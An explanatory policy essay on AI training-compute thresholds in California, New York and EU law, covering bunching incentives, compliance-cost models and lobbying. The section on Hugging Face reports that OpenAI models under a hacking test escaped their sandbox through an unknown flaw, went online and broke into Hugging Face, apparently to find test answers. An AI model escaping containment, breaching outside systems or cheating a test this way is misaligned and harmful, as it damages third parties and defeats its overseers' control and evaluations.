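On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said these included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had used considerably less. He also wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models, which developers usually keep secret.

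The figure covers pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure also includes the reinforcement learning that follows. This matters because California's definition counts both.

A reply to that post by another user, Vladimir Nesov, shows how far off an informed outsider can be. Nesov had previously estimated the compute behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and revised the estimate after the announcement. Applying the formula above to both sets of guesses gives:

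| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The earlier guess is three times the US threshold, and the revised one is about a quarter below it. Estimating from hardware gives a similar drop. Nesov had assumed about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers, and now assumes 25,000 working with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast. Together, these changes cut the number of operations to a quarter. Both versions are guesses, and the new one is partly based on the announcement, so it does not independently confirm what McCandlish wrote.

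#### Why this is not evidence of avoidance

There are several reasons to doubt that the law caused the apparent bunching below 10^26 FLOP in a dataset that placed several Claude models at 7 × 10^25.

Anthropic was training important models with less than 10^26 FLOP before any of the state laws existed. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train*, the company told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below that level and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The model came out in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger. If the compute used for later models grew more slowly than planned, the law could be the reason, but so could a better training method.

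McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Nesov suggests that new methods in 2026 may have made pretraining about three times as efficient. If so, a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods needs only 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold even if the developer never considered the law. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep models small, since smaller models cost less to run.

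Anthropic would gain little from avoiding the threshold anyway. Nesov thinks the largest Claude models of 2026 probably exceeded 10^26 operations, which is compatible with a statement about most Claude models. If so, Anthropic is already a frontier developer under California law, and keeping another model below the threshold would mainly spare it a report that its system card can replace.

The announcement also does not show how close the models are to the threshold. It would be consistent with models spread evenly from 10^25 to 10^26, which would not be a sign of bunching. A planned run that a developer shortened after a law passed would be better evidence of avoidance, but developers seldom publish such plans.

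#### The incident at Hugging Face

McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not just the size of a single training run. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving out an incident at Hugging Face, a large repository of open-source AI tools.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the internet. They used it to get online and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

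But compute may not have been the deciding factor. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. If so, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident even if every model involved had used 10^27 FLOP. Lowering the compute threshold would cover more models without changing which incidents a developer has to report.

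### Lobbying over the thresholds

Companies can also respond to a threshold by trying to move it. An earlier version of SB 53 applied its heavier duties to developers with more than $100 million in revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's sponsors accepted changes to address opposition. These changes raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluded models below the compute threshold.

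For a developer whose revenue doubles every year, the higher revenue threshold delays the heavier duties by about two years and four months. The sponsors also gave up a provision that would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer as technology changed. Another California State Assembly analysis describes this provision in an earlier version of the bill, and the later analysis lists it among the deletions.

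New York then replaced its original thresholds, which were based on a developer's compute spending, with California's. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on training but has nothing to sell would have exceeded the original thresholds. Under the final law, it has the lighter duties of a frontier developer until its revenue passes $500 million.

California may now reconsider this. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and the resulting report appeared on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it recommends:

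- minimum safety standards that the state would set
- independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
- state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

The report also addresses who the law covers. In *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, agrees that significant spending on AI research and development should make a company a large frontier developer regardless of its revenue. A laboratory with that level of spending but no sales would then have all the duties of a large frontier developer.

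A research-spending trigger would give AI developers an incentive to move costs out of the research category, the opposite of the incentive under China's InnoCom programme. Such triggers are only recommendations so far, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to start on legislation in January.

The recommendations would also make the existing thresholds more important. Continuous outside testing could cost a developer far more than a report on each model, so if legislators required it above the 10^26 threshold, developers would have a stronger reason to stay below that threshold.

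#### The proposal for 10^25

The main dispute over compute is whether the US threshold should fall to the EU's level. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regarded 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds.

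David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the change. In October, he wrote that a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, and that small developers would find the costs harder to absorb than large laboratories would (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

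The point about costs has some merit, since most compliance costs do not grow with revenue. A company that favours stricter rules may gain if they burden its competitors more than itself. Anthropic predicted that it would be more affected than others, but it was referring to the number of models covered, which is a poor measure of the burden when each extra model needs only a short report.

However, a low compute threshold need not burden small companies if the law also sets a minimum developer size, as the state laws do for their heavier duties. IT之家 describes Anthropic's proposal as one for large developers, but whether the bill would spare start-ups depends on how it defines "large" and what it requires of other developers.

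Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for leading models is also hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure. Sacks's figure puts leading models a hundred times above 10^25, but if some of the models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, those models were less than ten times above it. Both could be right if developers differ greatly in efficiency, or if Sacks means only the very largest models.

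The word "eventually" in Sacks's objection is easier to defend. Computing gets cheaper, and GovAI's forecast suggests that a fixed threshold will cover many more models than it does today. But the forecast counts models rather than companies, and a few laboratories could account for a large share of them. Better algorithms also tend to reduce the number of models covered, since they let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute.

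In the EU, companies have lobbied in the opposite direction, asking the Commission to raise its threshold of 10^25. Like the MI325X, a threshold that legislators have negotiated with the companies it affects makes bunching harder to interpret. If legislators set the threshold just above what particular developers already do, those developers will be just below it without having changed anything.

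#### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic are also discussing limits that are not based on compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after its first stage of training. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and that each laboratory not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

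Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to McCandlish's post the same day with the company's own figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that basing a limit on it has three drawbacks. An obvious one is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory that had reached its limit could stop pretraining and put more compute into reinforcement learning, much as Nvidia improved the H20's memory when the rule limited only its processing.

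A threshold based on loss would at least account for better algorithms, which a FLOP threshold cannot do. A developer that finds a way to train with a third of the compute can build a stronger model and stay below 10^26 FLOP, but it would still reach a given loss, using less compute than before. Bunching would also have a different meaning, because if several laboratories stopped just short of a shared loss limit while they worked on monitoring, the agreement would be working as intended.

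### A simulation of firms learning where the threshold is

Some of these proposals would replace a single precise number with broader judgements about a model's abilities. A precise rule is easier to follow, but it may also help firms find the cheapest way to barely comply. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) explores this trade-off with simulated firms.

In the simulation, 80 firms compete for 240 periods. In each period, a firm chooses one of seven strategies, ranging from doing much more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn from experience which strategies pay, and they copy profitable competitors. The regulator sees only an imperfect signal of how risky each firm's conduct is. The simulation compares rules that are more and less "computable", meaning clear and machine-readable. When the rule is more computable, the signal is more accurate, firms adjust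 faster, and profitable strategies spread more easily.

He ran each type of regulation 30 times and measured the share of firms whose conduct was legal but close to the threshold, within a margin of about 8% of the threshold's starting value. The table gives the averages for the last 30% of each run.

| Regulation | Firms just inside the threshold | The same share according to the signal | Harm to consumers |
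|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 36.7% | 28.1% | 0.175 |
| Clear rule, never updated | 41.1% | 40.3% | 0.202 |
| Clear rule, updated when harm or clustering rises | 40.9% | 39.9% | 0.194 |
| Clear rule, updated, with safeguards against gaming | 38.0% | 37.3% | 0.177 |

The clear rule increased real clustering by 4.4 percentage points, but clustering in the signal rose by 12.2 points, mostly because measurement improved. Someone who saw only the signal would conclude that the rule had changed firms' behaviour almost three times as much as it had. Similarly, if a law made AI developers report their exact training compute, existing clusters that rough estimates had hidden might appear in the data.

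Updating the rule reduced harm slightly but barely changed how many firms stayed close to the threshold, because they followed it to its new position. The safeguards, which add some randomness to which firms the regulator audits and separately check for actual harm, worked better without changing the expected number of audits. The harm check can trigger an intervention even when a firm complies with the written rule.

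Most of the reduction in harm came from the harm check. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with both safeguards, 0.179 without the random audits and 0.197 without the harm check. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is a similar backstop. According to He, however, the benefit depends on the regulator being able to observe harmful conduct, which is difficult when the harm is a rare catastrophe.

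The numbers in the table describe an invented market. He chose the cost, price advantage and harm of every strategy instead of estimating them from data, and made strategies near the threshold cheaper than ordinary compliance. Even under the vague rule, more than a third of firms ended up near the threshold. He also assumed that clearer rules make it easier to copy competitors, so the greater clustering under clear rules is not very surprising.

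He presents the results as evidence about a mechanism, not about any real industry. They show that learning, imitation and cheap strategies near a threshold together are enough to produce clustering, and that an outcome-based check can reduce it under the same assumptions. They cannot show how many AI developers would cluster below 10^26 FLOP. The simulated firms also had far more practice than a real laboratory gets. A developer that trained five large models a year would need 48 years to make 240 such choices.

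## Predicted responses to compute and revenue triggers

The formula for a fixed compliance cost gives a rough idea of how AI developers would respond to a compute threshold. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?*, some observers worry about a "regulatory cliff", where companies stay just below 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. For compute, the size of this effect depends mainly on the cost of complying relative to the cost of the training run.

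### How much compute a developer would give up

For an AI developer, training compute takes the place of employees, and the cost of training at the threshold takes the place of the wage bill:

r = (1 + √(compliance cost / training cost at the threshold))²

Here r is the compute the marginal buncher would use without the law, divided by the threshold. This version assumes that θ, which sets how quickly returns to extra compute diminish, is 0.5.

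Suppose that training with 10^26 FLOP costs $50 million and that compliance costs $2 million. Then r is 1.44. A developer that would otherwise use between 10^26 and 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP stops just below 10^26, while one planning to use more goes ahead. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, training costs only $5 million, so the same compliance cost raises r to about 2.7.

Recent estimates of training costs are much higher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide a model's training compute by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rental price. They assume Nvidia H800 chips that run at 15% to 35% of their top speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, with a middle value of about $260 million. One-year rental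 contracts for the similar H100 were within that hourly price range, rising from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Newer chips would lower the cost of the run, while a lot of reinforcement learning would raise it because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

The compliance cost is harder to estimate. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated it for the strictest version of the EU rules then under negotiation. It included five extra staff to evaluate each model for several months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was about €1.0 million per model at 10^25 FLOP and €1.4 million at 10^26. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, which gave it a reason to estimate low, but it used San Francisco salaries and other assumptions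 that tend to raise the estimate. So $2 million seems reasonable for staff and testing, though it leaves out legal risk and any delay to a model's release.

The Future Society also expressed these costs as shares of investment, 0.42% at 10^25 FLOP and 0.07% at 10^26. Those shares are too low to use in the formula because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. The rental price better measures what one training run uses up.

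This table shows how r changes with the inputs.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Training cost | Compliance cost | r if θ = 0.5 | r if θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $50 million (illustrative) | $2 million | 1.44 | 1.76 |
| 10^26 | $260 million | $2 million | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| 10^26 | $260 million | $10 million | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| 10^25 | $5 million (illustrative) | $2 million | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 10^25 | $26 million | $2 million | 1.6 | 2.1 |

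With the newer training costs, the US threshold should hold back only developers that would otherwise have exceeded it by up to about 20% or 30%. The EU threshold could hold back developers planning to use up to twice the compute it allows. The right θ for AI is unknown. Garicano and colleagues preferred 0.8 for French firms, but that value describes how managers' returns diminish as they hire more workers, which has no obvious connection to training a model.

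The formula also gives the cost a law would have to impose to cause a large response. For a developer to cut a planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in half, crossing the threshold would have to cost about $45 million if θ is 0.5, or $17 million if it is 0.8. Current duties probably cost far less. Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws, and it recommends continuous outside testing, which might cost closer to these amounts.

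Several things could move r over time or between developers:

- **Experiments.** Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for only 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. If a larger model also needs proportionally more experiments, the real cost of scaling up is four to ten times higher, and r at 10^26 falls to between 1.06 and 1.09.
- **Cheaper chips.** Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Three more years at that rate would cut the cost of 10^26 FLOP from $260 million to about $79 million and raise r from 1.18 to 1.34.
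- **Cheaper compliance.** Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* expects AI to reduce the cost of some compliance tasks, which would lower r again.
- **Earlier crossings.** A developer that has already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP keeps most of its duties in California whatever it trains next. For its later models, r is close to 1. In the EU, each model above the threshold needs its own evaluation.

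### How long developers would wait

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold. A developer whose compute grows 4.5-fold a year takes about three months to grow by a factor of 1.44. With the newer cost estimate, r is 1.18, and growing by that factor takes about six weeks. At 10^25 FLOP, r is 1.6, and the growth takes about four months.

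Developers train large models one at a time, and compute can jump from one to the next. If each large model uses 4.5 times as much compute as the last, a developer has only about an 11% chance of planning one between 10^26 and 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP. Most developers would skip that range and not have to choose whether to stay below the threshold. The corresponding chance at the EU threshold is about a third.

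### Whether bunching would be visible

Suppose that 20 models fall in each tenfold range of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. This is close to the 23 models with estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's list of large models, which ends in mid-2025. About three models would move below 10^26 FLOP if r is 1.44, and one or two would if r is 1.18.

With exact compute figures for every model, three extra models between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP might be enough to reveal bunching. An even spread would put about one model in that range, so three more would make four. Chance alone would put four or more there about 1.5% of the time. One or two extra models would be indistinguishable from chance.

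Outsiders seldom have exact compute figures. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24. With an error of 2.2, the estimate for a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP could be 4.5 × 10^25 or 2.2 × 10^26.

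Errors of this size would hide the three models almost completely. Some of them would have appeared below the threshold even without moving, and about half would still appear above it after moving. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected number of models that appear below 10^26 rises by only about a quarter of a model. A statistical test would need more than 10,000 models in each tenfold range of compute to detect the shift.

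Epoch AI's list also shows how estimates can create a false pattern. Six of its models have estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times as many as an even spread would produce. These models are just above the EU threshold, where the theory predicts a gap. One of them, Inflection-2.5, is there because Epoch AI raised an estimate of 8.4 × 10^24, assuming that the model used at least as much compute as its predecessor. The list leaves out models that are clearly below 10^25, so it cannot show whether models bunch just below the threshold.

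A forecast would not work as the counterfactual distribution either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. That range is too wide to detect three missing models. The projection did not account for any effect of regulation on the number of models. It also did not model better algorithms, which may explain why most of Anthropic's models in 2026 stayed below the threshold.

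### The revenue trigger

To stay below the revenue trigger, a developer would have to turn customers away, which is expensive. Suppose the extra duties cost $5 million a year and the developer keeps 50 cents of each additional dollar of revenue after the cost of serving the customer. Stopping at $500 million is worthwhile only if the developer's revenue would otherwise be less than $510 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year grows from $500 million to $510 million in about ten days. Even if the duties cost $20 million, the upper limit would be $540 million, which the company would reach in about six weeks.

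Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, many developers would never have a year in the range. For example, a company might earn $300 million one year and $600 million the next. A developer that expects to end the year slightly above the threshold could delay some contracts until January, but that would usually postpone the duties by only a year and would show investors slower growth. Bunching is more likely among developers whose revenue has stalled near $500 million, and there may be very few of them.

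Companies with large revenue from other businesses have more reason to respond, because the law adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. A retailer or bank with billions in sales cannot get its revenue below $500 million, so it can avoid the heavier duties only by staying below 10^26 FLOP. Its first frontier model would trigger all the duties at once. If they cost $10 million, r is 1.43 instead of 1.18. Such a company may also be able to buy access to another developer's frontier model, or lightly modify one, instead of training its own.

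*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that general measures of company size may cover large firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. It also warns that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. A laboratory with a lot of compute but almost no sales can escape the heavier duties, and this gap in coverage does not appear as bunching because the laboratory's revenue is far below the threshold.

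### Predictions for each response

Training less is only one way developers could respond. The table gives a prediction for each response, and the discussion below explains the evidence and what would reveal it.

| Response | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training less | Very few models at 10^26 FLOP, mainly from companies new to frontier training; somewhat more at 10^25 | Moderate |
| Shifting work to post-training or inference | Inference keeps growing, mostly for commercial reasons; post-training offers little escape | High for the growth, low for the law's share of it |
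| Declaring less | Developers near a threshold choose favourable counting methods; few large ones report false figures | Moderate |
| Delaying | Rare at 10^26 FLOP; a few months at most for some models at 10^25 | Moderate |
| Regrouping | Almost no splitting of companies; perhaps more minority stakes in place of takeovers | High for splitting, low for stakes |
| Lobbying | The most common response, with the largest effect | High |

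#### Training less

Vehicle and chip design are the closest comparisons, since engineers there can also choose the measured quantity in advance. Japanese carmakers and Nvidia designed products that fell very close to their thresholds, and an AI developer could probably do the same with a training run. But the carmakers and Nvidia had much more to gain. Nvidia kept access to a large market, while a developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP might save $2 million on a run that costs over $200 million.

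The best evidence of a response would be a training plan that a developer scaled back after a law passed. Published compute figures could also help if several developers reported between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and hardly any reported slightly more. However, developers below the threshold have more reason to publish their compute than those above it, so the published figures could exaggerate this pattern. The evidence would be much stronger if the US threshold later fell to 10^25 FLOP and the cluster moved to just below the new threshold.

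#### Shifting work to post-training or inference

When a rule limits one attribute, designers often improve another, as Nvidia did with the H20's memory. An AI developer could similarly do less pretraining and more work afterwards. In California this would not help if the extra work were further training, because that also counts towards the threshold. For the EU, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies.

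*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main compute thresholds do not cover inference, the computation a model uses to answer requests, although models can become more capable by using more computation for each answer. Erben and colleagues also observe that the link between pretraining compute and ability has weakened as developers have adopted such methods.

Developers have good commercial reasons to use more inference, so its growth is not evidence that they are avoiding a threshold. It would be more telling if models just below a threshold relied more heavily on inference than models well below or well above it. Checking this would require data on both training and inference, which developers rarely publish.

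#### Declaring less

French firms understated their headcounts when nobody checked the figures, and Chinese firms relabelled other expenses as research. Reported training compute has some of the same weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may need to monitor a developer's computing resources to check its figure. They also describe an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance".

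However, a developer near 10^26 FLOP may be able to report a figure below the threshold without lying, because it can choose how to count. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to measure training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, and the other uses the model's size and the amount of training data. If the first gives 1.05 × 10^26 and the second gives 9.7 × 10^25, the developer could defend the lower figure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such counting, and an agreed standard would leave developers less choice.

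A large developer takes more risk by reporting a false figure. Many employees know roughly how big a training run was, and California protects those who report serious dangers. A cloud company may also have records of the chips it rented out. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two measurements, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. If developers did misreport, declared compute would fall short of the figure from hardware records most often for training runs just above the threshold, as French headcounts did above 49.

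#### Delaying

Gourio and Roys found that French firms were unusually likely to stay at 49 employees for another year. An AI developer would save very little by waiting to cross a threshold. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a month's delay saves about $170,000. A training run that costs $260 million and lasts 100 days uses $2.6 million of computing a day, so the saving would pay for about an hour and a half of training. A developer would not leave that many chips idle to avoid the law, though it might use them to train a smaller model first.

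In California, stretching out the run or releasing the model later would not help, because the law covers a developer from the start of training. Erben and colleagues suggest that EU developers notify the Commission even earlier, when they commit resources to pretraining.

A deliberate delay would be hard to identify from outside because chip shortages also delay training. SemiAnalysis reports that on-demand rental capacity had sold out in early 2026. The most useful evidence would come from a developer that had enough chips for a planned run, trained a smaller model just below the threshold, and started the larger one a few months later.

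#### Regrouping

Some Spanish companies split up to avoid closer tax monitoring, but the affiliate rule in the US AI laws largely prevents this tactic.

The affiliate rule could have more effect on investment. A laboratory that sells a minority stake to a large company counts only its own revenue, as long as the investor does not control it. If the large company buys the laboratory outright, their revenues count together. This gives both sides a small reason to prefer a minority stake, but big technology companies were already buying such stakes before the laws existed. If the size of new stakes changed after 2025, especially if more of them fell just short of control, that would be some evidence of a response. Tax, competition law and the price of the laboratory would probably affect the choice more.

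#### Lobbying

Companies have already helped to change these thresholds, as when objections to SB 53 led California's legislators to raise its revenue threshold.

A successful campaign to raise a threshold benefits a developer far more than stopping just below it. If a legislature raised a compute threshold tenfold, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would have about 17 more months before its models reached it. Using slightly less compute in training would gain only a few weeks. Since Brookings expects the California law to cover only a handful of companies, each would receive a large share of the benefit.

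Developers' lobbying should focus more on regulators in New York than in California. California's Department of Technology recommends updates every year, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains, but the legislature decides. New York gives its regulators direct power to make rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

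Public comments and lobbying records would show much of the effort to change thresholds. A new threshold slightly above the compute or revenue of companies that had lobbied for it would be further evidence of their influence. Some developers will push for lower thresholds, as Anthropic has, so a change in either direction could be a response to lobbying.

### Where the comparison with other firms breaks down

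Economists could see the French spike because 9,916 firms reported 49 employees over seven years. Only a few companies train frontier models, so one laboratory's decision could create or remove any cluster. These companies also watch each other closely. Under the formula, slightly less compute makes a model only slightly less valuable, but a small difference could decide which laboratory has the best model and wins a large contract. A developer in that position would give up much less compute than the formula predicts.

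Some developers may want the law to cover them. In the UK, 43% of companies below the VAT threshold had registered anyway. An AI developer might similarly gain from telling business customers that its models meet a frontier safety law. If this benefit were worth $1 million, the net cost of crossing would fall from $2 million to $1 million, and r at 10^26 would fall from 1.18 to 1.13. If the benefit were worth more than the compliance cost, models might cluster just above the threshold, and developers would have a reason to report more compute.

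In the EU, a developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP may still face the duties, because the Commission can designate smaller models. Bommasani and colleagues note that a scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. If a developer expects a 50% chance of designation just below the threshold, stopping there saves only half the compliance cost on average, which reduces r from 1.6 to 1.4. The chance of designation is probably much lower for an ordinary model, so this effect should be strongest for the most capable models.

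All three differences suggest less bunching than the formula predicts, but the estimated compliance cost could be too low, which would mean more bunching. French owners may have avoided works councils partly because they disliked sharing authority, which does not appear in any budget. AI executives might dislike publishing their safety plans or reporting incidents, particularly if they expect the reports to lead to lawsuits. If they would pay $20 million to avoid that, r at 10^26 would be about 1.6, even though staff and testing cost only $2 million.
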